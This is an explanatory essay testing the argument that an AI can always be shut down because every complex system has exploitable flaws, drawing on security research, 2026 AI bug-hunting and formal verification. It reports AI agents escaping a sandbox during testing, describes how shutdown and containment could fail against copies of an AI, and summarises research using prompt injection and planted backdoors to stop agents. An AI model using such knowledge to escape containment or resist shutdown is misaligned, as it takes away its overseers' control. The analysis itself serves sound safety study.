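# Is every complex system hackable, and does that mean an advanced AI can always be shut down or contained?

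## What does the argument claim, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Most people who work in computer security assume that any complex system contains mistakes, and that an attacker who finds the right one can make the system do things its operator never permitted. An advanced AI system is software running on many computers, so the assumption seems to apply to it too. Some people find this reassuring because they think that if an AI began to do serious harm, the people who built it could hack it and shut it down.

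The question became practical in July 2026, when AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a sandbox, an isolated software environment, during testing at OpenAI. According to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), they got into a system belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sandboxes are meant to help with containment, which means keeping an AI system from affecting anything outside the machines and channels its operator permits. Members of Congress responded with bills on AI "kill switches". In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that nobody had yet made clear who would pull such a switch or what it would shut off.

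### The argument in four steps

An exploitable flaw, or vulnerability, is a defect in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone make a system do what its operator did not permit. The US standards agency NIST uses a broader definition. Its *vulnerabilities* (2025) includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls, so a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who phones would count. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that those responsible for the system do not yet know about, and so have had zero days to repair.

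With those terms, the argument runs:

1. Every complex system has exploitable flaws.
2. An advanced AI is a complex system.
3. So an advanced AI has exploitable flaws.
4. So its creators can disable it.

For this argument, disabling an AI means stopping every running copy long enough to prevent the harm in question. Stopping one copy, or all of them for a minute, may not prevent it.

The first three steps are easy to find in print. A 2019 World of Weird Things blog post, *yes, artificial intelligence could be hacked, but it wouldn’t be easy*, divides all systems, including AI, into those that attackers have already hacked and those they will hack. Song (2020), in *Breaking Your Neural Network with Adversarial Examples*, reasons that machine-learning models have vulnerabilities because they are software and all software has vulnerabilities. In Song's example, changing a few pixels in a picture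 of a stop sign makes a model read it as a 120 km/h sign with 99.9% confidence.

Step 4 has fewer named defenders, and those who come closest defend a modified version of it. Chen (2024), in *Backdoors might be good for AI safety*, suggests that the weaknesses of AI models could guarantee a way to shut them down, but proposes that developers plant the weakness themselves. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) want humanity to keep any superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) vulnerable to a kill switch, so that the threat of shutdown deters it from misbehaving.

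The conclusion is mostly something people say when the subject comes up. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell writes that "We can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He adds that Alan Turing had already raised the idea of turning off the power at strategic moments, without putting much faith in it. Officials at the British foreign ministry asked Sourbut, who wrote *Can't we just unplug it?*, whether AI could just be switched off when he briefed them on the subject.

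The version about flaws also appears in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in an entry headed *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?* The entry's answer is "No", on the grounds that fatal flaws such as a lack of creativity or an inability to understand love are Hollywood inventions. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the security engineer's point, because real systems have plenty of flaws of a different kind, such as bugs in the way a server handles memory.

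### What is "the system"?

The core of an AI system is its weights, the very long list of numbers that training produces. The weights are stored in a file and do nothing by themselves, but anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Serving software loads the weights, passes each request through the model and sends back the result. If the model works as an agent, other software carries out the commands it issues. All this software runs on an operating system, which divides the machine's memory and processors among programs. The system also depends on the chips that do the arithmetic, the electricity that powers them, and the network that connects the machines to each other and to the outside world.

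Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but that the strongest AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch.

Whether the argument works depends on which of these parts it means by "system". Step 1 is plausible mostly because people have been finding flaws in operating systems and ordinary server software for decades. Such a flaw may well give someone control of a machine, but it won't give them control of another machine that runs a copy of the same weights on different software. A flaw in the weights is present in every copy, so every copy of Song's model misreads the same doctored stop sign. But that flaw only changes the model's output, and a wrong answer isn't enough to halt the program. Someone can cut the power and network cables without exploiting any flaw.

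So "system" changes meaning during the argument. In step 1 it means a whole installation of computers, and in step 4 it means the AI, including anything that runs its weights anywhere. Using either meaning throughout would fix this, but each has a drawback. If "system" means the installation, the conclusion doesn't cover copies running elsewhere. If it means the model, the long record of broken operating systems is the wrong evidence, and the premise needs support from research on models.

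### From "there is a flaw" to "these people can use it in time"

Even if "hackable" has one fixed meaning and the first three steps are true, step 4 does not follow. The premise is that every system has a flaw, but the conclusion is about what particular people can do by a particular deadline. A thousand-page book almost certainly contains a misprint, but it doesn't follow that a given reader can find one this afternoon, or that the misprint they find will change the ending.

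Security engineers make the corresponding point about attackers. A vulnerability alone does no harm, the engineering association IEEE explains in its overview of the subject; harm takes somebody capable of exploiting it and a path by which to reach it. The same holds for a developer who wants to use a flaw for a rescue. For a flaw to serve as a means of shutdown, five things have to be true:

1. The flaw exists.
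2. The creators can find it.
3. They can reach it, meaning they can get their exploit to the place where the flaw is.
4. Using it stops every copy.
5. It works before the harm is done.

A shutdown can fail even if every complex system is hackable, as an invented case shows. An agent has copied itself to forty rented servers and is draining bank accounts. The servers use image-reading software with a flaw that crashes the machine when it opens a picture malformed in a certain way. The flaw is a zero-day, and the developer's engineers need a week to discover it. They then find that the agent doesn't open pictures from strangers. When they do get one through, it crashes only one server, which restarts a minute later, and by then the money is gone.

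The chance of a successful shutdown using a given flaw is the chance that the flaw exists, times the chance that the creators find it if it exists, times the chance that they reach it if they have found it, and so on down the list. The premise sets the first factor to 1 but doesn't determine the rest. If each of the other four were 80% (a figure chosen only for illustration), the product would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

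A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that complex systems have many flaws. If a system has 100 flaws, each with an independent 1% chance of meeting all the conditions, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Having many flaws helps a good deal with finding one, but much less with copies and deadlines, because either of these can make many exploits fail at once. If nobody knows where some of the copies are running, no exploit that has to be sent to a known machine can reach them, and once a deadline has passed, it is too late to use any of the flaws.

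The creators' position seems strongest when it comes to finding the flaw, because they have the source code and the weights, which outsiders often lack. But *Can we just pull the plug?*, another entry in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent adversary would know its own vulnerabilities better than people do and plan around them. The supplement is describing a machine well beyond human level, so how much of this applies to a given AI depends on how capable that AI is.

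A shutdown could also fail for lack of time, even if every other condition were met. Sourbut notes that if something becomes powerful fast enough, people cannot react in time to turn it off, whatever access they have in principle. Axios reports that under a procedure OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident, when an automated monitor raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. A developer who only started looking for a zero-day when the alarm sounded would be unlikely to find one in that time.

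### Three versions of the argument

People who say that an AI's creators could always disable it may have different methods in mind, and how much each of the five conditions matters depends on the method.

The version closest to the four steps relies on an accidental flaw and has to meet all five conditions. It also requires developers to keep a flaw they know about, which they would normally repair. Keeping it as a way to stop the AI in an emergency would leave it open to everyone else.

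In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) came close to testing this version. The flaw they used is prompt injection, in which text placed in what an AI reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Criminals use it to hijack agents, and Lee and colleagues asked whether a website owner could use it to halt one. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful assignments, hid a stopping text in the second page each agent visited, and counted how often the agent quit at once, leaving out runs in which it had already refused by itself.

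In the best case, a text that the researchers had optimised by trial and error stopped 98% of runs by an agent built on the model Grok-4.3. Averaged over thirteen combinations of agent and model, the same text stopped 47% of runs, and about 16% when the agent's operator had told it beforehand to ignore such signals. These figures slightly overstate how well the method would work as a means of shutdown, because the experiment made sure that the agent saw the text. In the terms above, Lee and colleagues assumed that the creators could reach the flaw and measured what happened next.

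The text also stopped agents that were doing harmless tasks. Agents built on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of a set of such tasks when the pages were clean, 22% when the pages carried the optimised text, and less than 1% when they carried a cruder handwritten command. So this accidental flaw is real and sometimes usable, but exploiting it gives only a chance of stopping one agent and can stop harmless agents as well.

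A second method is to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a system or a hidden trigger for a behaviour. Chen proposes one, and Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, imagines training a secret shutdown phrase into a model. A developer who plants a working backdoor knows that it exists and where it is, so the first two conditions are met, but the others may not be. Chen concedes that if a model has already spread copies of itself, triggering the backdoor in all of them would be as hard as tracking them all down, and that retraining a model easily removes a backdoor.

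An ordinary off switch is an authorised control that stops a system without exploiting a flaw. This is what legislators usually mean by a kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressman Ted Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the controls this involves: refusing new requests, cutting off users, reducing the computing power a model gets, and shutting it down completely.

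As long as the developer controls every machine on which the AI runs, an off switch can meet all five conditions without anyone having to discover a vulnerability. Bill Gates thinks this is still the situation. Giella reports him saying that AI systems do not yet seize computers by themselves and resist shutdown. If he is right, the creators of today's systems can usually stop them, whether or not every complex system is hackable.

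Step 1 does not support the backdoor or off-switch versions of the argument. A backdoor or an off switch would work on a system with no accidental flaws, and would probably work better, because the AI could not use a flaw to tamper with it. Only the version that relies on accidental flaws needs step 1, and that version has the most conditions left to meet.

The premise also supports the opposite conclusion, because sandboxes, monitoring software and off switches are complex systems too, and a capable AI might find their flaws before its creators do. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this case about the AI models that developers use to train and check other AI models, arguing that these are probably as exploitable as the rest.

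## Why do security engineers say that every complex system has exploitable flaws?

Security engineers were saying that every complex system has exploitable flaws well before anyone applied the idea to AI. In March 1989, a Scientific American column quoted the computer scientist Gene Spafford as saying that the only truly secure system is one that is switched off, "cast in a block of concrete" and shut away behind lead walls and armed guards, and that he had his doubts even about that one, according to the quotation collection *Gene Spafford*. Schneier, then chief technology officer of a security company, wrote in *A Plea for Simplicity* (1999) that "the worst enemy of security is complexity."

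Spafford was joking, but he later made the same point seriously in a passage that the wiki page *Perfect Security* reproduces. He argued that it makes no sense to ask how to secure a system against all threats, because hardware fails, people make mistakes, and some attacks are unexpected.

### Size, connections and borrowed parts

Programmers make mistakes, and larger programs are likely to contain more of them. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) cites an estimate of three to six defects per thousand lines of well-written code. Few of these matter for security. Ozment and Schechter counted about one reported vulnerability per 150,000 lines in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. At that rate, a system of 20 million lines would still have more than a hundred, not counting flaws that nobody has reported.

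Code size is only a rough guide to the number of flaws, though. Ozment and Schechter compared eight versions of OpenBSD and found no significant link between the amount of new code and the number of flaws in it, but with only eight data points they could easily have missed one. A study of cryptographic libraries, quoted in Gutmann's *Complexity vs. security* (2026), did find a strong correlation between complexity and insecurity, and roughly one publicly catalogued flaw per thousand new lines. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, found almost ten times as many flaws per line in the Firefox browser as in OpenBSD. The number of flaws evidently also depends a good deal on who writes the code and what it is for.

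Connections between components add flaws that no single component contains. Ten components can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred in 4,950. Schneier gives examples from the 1990s. Engineers had long known that mail-handling programs had to be secure, but then viruses began to spread through Word and Excel documents, and it emerged that a rogue printer driver could compromise Windows NT.

Ordinary testing doesn't do much to help find exploitable flaws. A tester can check that the right password opens an account, but cannot try everything else that might open it. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that a system is secure. Schneier goes further and claims that no amount of beta testing can ever uncover a security flaw, which is too strong, since testers do find some.

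*Security and Cheap Complexity* (Schneier, 2022) explains why manufacturers mostly don't avoid this problem even in simple products. For most of history, a complex device cost more than a simple one. Now that factories mass-produce general-purpose processors, it is often cheaper to buy one and program it to behave like a simple device than to design a simple chip. A thermostat may therefore contain an operating system.

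Most software also contains a lot of code its makers didn't write. In Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, the co-founder of an accounting software company compares his firm's own code to the top layer of a cake, with layers of open-source software underneath. Volunteers maintain much of that software and may lack the time to handle bug reports.

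The people who install and use a system can also make it exploitable. For example, an administrator can leave a factory password on a well-written program. According to the same article, most attackers use flaws that are already public, steal login details or trick employees instead of using zero-days. Counting these as flaws of "the system" makes the premise much easier to defend, but it means that the system includes the staff.

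Engineers add that a defender has to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. This is true of a single barrier, but companies usually have several, so an attacker who gets past one often needs another flaw to get past the next. In the shutdown argument, the AI's creators are in the attacker's position, but one flaw is enough for them only if exploiting it stops every copy of the AI.

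### A backdoor that is in none of the source code

Reading a program's source code, the text that programmers write, is not enough to rule out flaws. A program called a compiler translates the source code into the binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a binary can contain a backdoor even if every line of the source code is clean.

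His method relies on the C compiler being written in C, so each version compiles the next. This lets information pass from one binary to the next without appearing in the source. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler can't translate the symbol, so the programmer first writes the number 11 into the source and compiles it. The new binary accepts the symbol, and the programmer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. The source no longer contains the number, but every later compiler gets it from the binary that compiled it.

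Thompson passed on a backdoor in the same way:

1. He added code to the compiler that checks whether it is translating the Unix login program. If so, it inserts an instruction to accept a password known to Thompson, in addition to the user's own.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice that. So he added a second piece of code, which checks whether the compiler is translating a compiler, and if so inserts both pieces into the result. For this the code has to be able to reproduce itself, a trick that programmers already knew.
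3. He compiled the altered source once and installed the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both pieces from the source.

After that, a suspicious administrator can read the source code of the login program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, and rebuild both, but the installed compiler puts the backdoor back each time.

Thompson built this backdoor and tried it on colleagues in about 1975. They noticed it because a bug in its code made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself. For *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) asked Thompson for the original code, which was 99 lines plus a 20-line script, and ran it on an emulator of the old system. Cox rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source and could still log in as the administrator with Thompson's secret password.

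Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, and he added that the same kind of backdoor in a processor's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to detect. But engineers now have a defence against the compiler version. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the final output should be identical, bit for bit, to what the suspect compiler produces from that source. If the two match, a backdoor could remain only if both compilers contain the same one, which is unlikely if different people wrote them independently.

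So inspecting source code isn't enough, and trust in a system always rests on the tools that built it. This doesn't mean every system has a backdoor. Cox says that attackers have much easier methods, and that surprisingly little goes wrong considering how carelessly people run strangers' code.

### What the mathematics rules out

Some people cite mathematical theorems as stronger support for the premise than experience. These theorems prove that certain security questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case.

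The most general of these is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. It covers any yes-or-no question about what programs do when they run, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for all programs.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the question "does this program ever publish the password file?" For any program A that has nothing to do with passwords, we could write a new program that first runs A and then publishes the file. The new program publishes the file only if A finishes, so the checker's answer would also tell us whether A finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it finishes, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

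Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved a similar result about access rights in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They describe a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each file. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the file, and a fixed set of commands changes the table. In one example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and becomes their owner. An owner can grant rights to others, and Sam lets Joe run Code and read Data.

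A security engineer wants to know whether some sequence of commands could ever give an untrusted user a right they should not have. One can work this out by hand for Sam and Joe, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do it for every possible set of commands and every starting table. The commands can make the table imitate a general-purpose computer, with the right leaking only if that computer reaches a particular state, so an algorithm that could always detect leaks would also solve Turing's halting problem.

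*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) used a neater construction. Suppose a detector D can tell whether any given program is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. One can then write a program that runs D on itself, infects other programs if D labels it harmless, and does nothing if D labels it a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no detector can classify every program correctly.

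These results rule out a universal checker by showing that every checker fails on some program, but they don't show that every program has a flaw, as the premise claims. A program that prints "hello" and stops has no password file to leak, and a person can see that without a universal checker.

Harrison and colleagues were careful about this themselves. They compare their result to a fact about grammars: no algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people routinely prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is not. In the same year, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a protection system for which an algorithm can settle the safety question, in time proportional to the system's size. Cohen, too, noted that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus. (Chess and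 White later found theoretical exceptions, viruses that no error-free detector can identify even after an analyst has taken them apart completely.)

Engineers can also work around the theorems in practice. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, says of such results that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". A checker can reject every dangerous program if it also rejects some harmless ones. Engineers can write programs in a restricted form that makes checking possible, or supply a proof with the program, which is the idea behind formal verification.

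The theorems support only the more modest claim that no tool can determine, for every program, whether it is secure. Most large systems were not designed to be checkable, so without such a tool their engineers don't know whether they have found every flaw.

### How long flaws survive

If the theorems don't establish the premise, the evidence for it has to come from real software, particularly software that people have searched hard for flaws. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD for this reason. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between 1998 and 2005 back to the version in which each first appeared. Of these, 62% had been in the code since before the study period began, and it took at least 2.6 years to find half of that older group.

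The searching did seem to be working, as reports of the older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Rescorla had earlier looked at other systems in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* and could not rule out that people would keep finding flaws at the same rate indefinitely. Ozment and Schechter's model implied that people had found about 68% of OpenBSD's older flaws by the end of 2005, which would leave around 40. But Ozment and Schechter had no measure of search effort, so some of the decline could be due to fewer people looking.

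Shi and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and found that OpenBSD kept getting more secure. But they also found that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, so new versions keep introducing new flaws.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, used data on a private group's secret collection of zero-day exploits. On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter of the exploits lasted a decade or longer, another quarter lasted less than 18 months, and severe flaws did not disappear faster than minor ones.

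The chance that an outsider would independently find and disclose a given flaw within a year was 5.7%. If that rate held steady, about a third of the flaws would become public within 6.9 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and possibly unusual. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rediscovery rates in a different set of data, at 12.7% overall and 21.9% for Android. Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that the choice of time period can change the rate considerably, which may explain part of the disagreement.

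Even the higher figures suggest there were many flaws to find. If two people each find 100 flaws in a program and only ten are the same, the method biologists use to estimate fish populations from two catches gives an estimate of 1,000 flaws in total (100 × 100 ÷ 10). This assumes that both people search at random. The estimate will be too high if they specialise in different parts of the program, and too low if they both look in the same obvious places.

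This has both an advantage and a drawback for the AI's creators. A developer who knew of a flaw in those years could expect it to stay secret for some time, but could not count on finding the flaws that other people knew about.

### The surge of 2026

People did nearly all the searching behind those figures, and AI has since taken over much of that work. In March 2026 Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, found a flaw in OpenBSD that had been there since 1998. According to the Hindustan Times article, the search took two days and about $20,000 of computing, and turned up several dozen other issues. Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty code as a doctoral student, said most hackers wouldn't have looked at it because they would have assumed others had already searched it thoroughly.

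This flaw is very strong evidence for the premise because it remained in code that unusually security-conscious developers had maintained for 27 years and that researchers had used as their example of software that improves with age. The flaw could crash OpenBSD, so it might help someone stop an AI running on that operating system.

The number of recorded software flaws has grown rapidly. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) endorsed a comment on X that 3% of all critical software flaws ever recorded had become known in the previous month. The commenter also projected about 100,000 more flaws of all kinds that year, which would add about 26% to the all-time total.

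Repairs have not kept pace with bug reports. HackerOne, a company that handles bug reports for others, said in the spring that submissions had risen 76% in a year and that the average time to fix a bug had grown from 160 days to 230. Attackers have also become faster. Sergej Epp, a security executive quoted in the same article, calculates that the average gap between the disclosure of a flaw and an attack using it fell from 847 days eight years ago to 23 days in 2025, and that in 2026 most attacks came within a day.

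Many of these flaws are old, so they don't mean that software has suddenly become worse, and each repair removes one, as Josh Aas points out in ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026). He guesses that projects with enough money and motivation, such as Firefox, could remove perhaps 95% of their existing flaws by the end of 2026. A program has a finite number of flaws, so in theory its developers could remove them all, though they probably couldn't tell that they had, and any later change might introduce a new one. Aas expects that the vast majority of projects without the means or the will to search their code this way will be extremely vulnerable. But he also mentions a few projects so well built that AI models find few flaws in them, which makes it harder to defend the claim that every complex system is exploitable.

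### What is left after fixing 99%

Removing nearly all of a system's flaws may not be enough to make it secure. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and its developers find and fix each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average ten flaws remain, and the chance that none remains is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

If the system starts with 20 flaws instead, the same developers have about a 0.82 chance (0.99²⁰) of removing them all. To do as well with 1,000 flaws, they would have to miss only one in 5,000 instead of one in 100, which is probably harder than starting with less code.

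Repairs can also introduce new flaws. If each of the 990 fixes has a 1% chance of doing so, they add about ten, which brings the expected number left to about 20.

The assumption of independence often fails because flaws share a common cause, such as a programmer who makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose all 1,000 flaws are of one kind, and there is a 99% chance that the developers' tool recognises that kind. The expected number left is still ten, but the developers now have a 99% chance of removing every flaw and a 1% chance of removing none.

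Flaws can also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose that 980 of the 1,000 are certain to be found, and each of the other 20 has a 50% chance. The search still finds 99% of the flaws on average, leaving ten, but the chance of finding them all is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Real software probably has both features, which shift that chance in opposite directions, so a developer who knows only that a search finds 99% of flaws can't calculate the chance that none is left.

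## Could software be made free of exploitable flaws after all?

In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that it expected to be able to find them all. Security engineers had long considered this impossible, but Mozilla thought software companies might soon do it. If Mozilla is right, the premise that every complex system has exploitable flaws describes what programmers have managed so far, not a necessary property of software.

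Mozilla had been using AI models to search Firefox for security bugs since February. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 in version 148. An early version of Mythos, the model that found the 1998 flaw in OpenBSD, then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in version 150. Mozilla's follow-up post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, lists a sample of them, including two that were 15 and 20 years old. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary actions such as visiting a web page could trigger them.

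Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month throughout 2025, according to totals the programmer Simon Willison copied from Mozilla's chart. It fixed 61 in February 2026 and 76 in March. In April it fixed 423, slightly more than in the previous fifteen months combined.

Mozilla's engineers gave each copy of the model one file, told it there was a bug in that part of the code, and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. A separate tool then checked whether the test case made Firefox misuse its memory. If it didn't, the model had to keep working. Fewer than 15 false alarms got through, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*.

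Mozilla argues that AI lets defenders afford a search for bugs that only attackers could pay for before. Automated tools used to miss many bugs that a skilled person could find by reading the code for months. An attacker could pay for those months because one bug was enough, but a defender couldn't pay for people to read everything that closely. Mythos has found every kind of bug that people find, and nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. From this, and because people designed Firefox in separate modules that they could reason about, Mozilla infers that later models won't discover whole new kinds of flaw.

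The claim that developers can find every flaw is doubtful. Mozilla bases its inference about later models on what one model had found in a few weeks, and the inference holds only while people still understand the code. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that if AI writes more of the software, programs may outgrow human understanding, and their bugs may grow more complex faster than the tools for finding them improve.

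### Is the supply of flaws running out?

If Mozilla is right, searches for flaws should eventually start to find none. That had not happened with Firefox by November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws, even though Mozilla had already hardened the browser with several generations of AI models, as one of its engineers told OpenAI in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

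Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them of high severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. This number isn't directly comparable with those listed for earlier versions, because Mozilla used to group the memory bugs its own staff found under a single public entry and now publishes one entry for each, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. But April's total of 423 also counted bugs individually. Version 159 came out only two weeks after version 158, and two releases like it would make about 330 fixes in four weeks, which is lower than April's figure but still more than ten times the rate of 2025. One release may not be typical, however.

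Security fixes now take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*.

A search that finds few flaws can miss many others, as happened with curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that Mythos had found only one vulnerability. Other people then joined the search, and a later release fixed 18, more than any previous curl update. One of the 18 dated from March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

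In August, after other AI systems had stopped reporting anything new, the security company AISLE (2026) submitted another 29 findings, 28 of them valid. The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities. A few days later Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that he saw no end to the reports and didn't expect fewer for several months.

Most of the flaws that remain in curl may be minor. All 18 flaws in the earlier release were of medium or low severity, and in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg described the results of another AI scan as fairly trivial problems that no user had ever run into. But he brought the October release forward by a few weeks because somebody had reported one "rather significant flaw", as he explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

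The number of flaws found in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows how much the result depends on the search method. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* reports that researchers at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws with older GPT models, about 600 after organising the models' work better, and about 1,000 after also training the models on the properties of known flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that GPT-6 Cyber has since reproduced 1,726. In *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, the security researcher Saxe (2026) borrows a comparison with fishing in a murky lake, where no longer catching fish may mean that the lake is empty or that you need a net.

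Developers are now fixing bugs in BPF, a part of the Linux kernel that runs small programs on behalf of other software, faster than new reports come in. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, added that most other parts of the kernel haven't reached that point, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm*. The progress in BPF is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many unreported bugs are left.

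A repair also protects only the people who have installed it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on the gap between Mozilla publishing a fix and users receiving it. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights), worked out from the published fixes which flaws they repaired, and built an attack that could read a visitor's files as soon as a page loaded. This took $1,000 worth of computing, and the model compromised six recent Firefox releases. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can get repairs to users quickly.

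### Removing a whole kind of flaw

Developers who look for bugs one at a time can miss some even with a 99% success rate. Changing the design can do better by making many bugs impossible at once.

Firefox is a good example. Many objects in JavaScript, the language of web pages and of much of the browser itself, share a template called a prototype. Outside researchers had earlier found ways to escape the sandbox around each website by altering these templates in Firefox's privileged main process. Mozilla froze the templates so that nothing could alter them, instead of repairing each case separately. When its engineers read the logs of the Mythos search, they saw that the model had tried this route many times and failed every time.

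The choice of programming language can have a similar effect. Of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159, Tamindir counts 97 in which the browser keeps using memory after releasing it, which may let an attacker fill that memory with something else. The compiler for Rust rejects programs that do this, except in sections the programmer has marked as unsafe. Mozilla uses Rust, but its engineers say they can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code, and that Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaw.

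Some exploitable flaws don't involve corrupting memory. Apple has built a defence into its newer devices against attacks that corrupt memory. This year Bynario, a seven-person company, found a way to take full control of a Mac through an old password system in its screen-sharing feature. Sims explains in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that Apple's defence didn't apply because the attack corrupted no memory.

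### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification goes further than either approach. Engineers state in formal logic exactly what a program should do, then prove that the program does it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. The proof covers all possible inputs, including those that no tester would think of. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a method that works for every program.

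The standard example is seL4, a kernel described by Klein and colleagues in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). A kernel has complete control of the machine, including which memory each program may use, so a flaw in it can undo all other protections. The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, while seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language because it does only a few jobs, such as dividing up memory, giving programs turns on the processor and passing messages between them. Everything else, including file and network handling, runs outside the kernel as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants that right.

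The proof had four stages:

1. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does. For the choice of which program runs next, for instance, it requires only that the kernel pick one that is ready to run.
2. They wrote a second specification that also says how the kernel does this, with its lists and the order in which it searches them.
3. They translated the C code into logic, giving every statement an exact meaning.
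4. They proved that the second specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the second one can do.

In the last stage, the team went through the kernel's operations one by one. They proved that if the machine's memory matches the state in the specification before an operation, it still matches afterwards, whatever the program asked for. Since the two match when the kernel starts, they match after every operation for as long as the machine runs. To prove this, the team also had to prove many facts that hold at all times, such as that no two of the kernel's objects overlap in memory.

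A kernel with this proof cannot crash or write outside its own data, because the specification doesn't allow either. Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the work on the proof found another 144. Later proofs showed that a program without the right capability can't change another program's data, or read it through the channels the proof covers.

seL4's security depends on its trusted computing base, the parts of the system that must all work correctly. In 2009 the team had to assume that the hardware, the C compiler, the assembly code and the code that starts the machine were correct. In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the compiler from this list by proving that the machine instructions do what the C code specifies. This also protects against Thompson's backdoor, at least in the kernel, because the proof would fail if the compiler added extra instructions to the binary.

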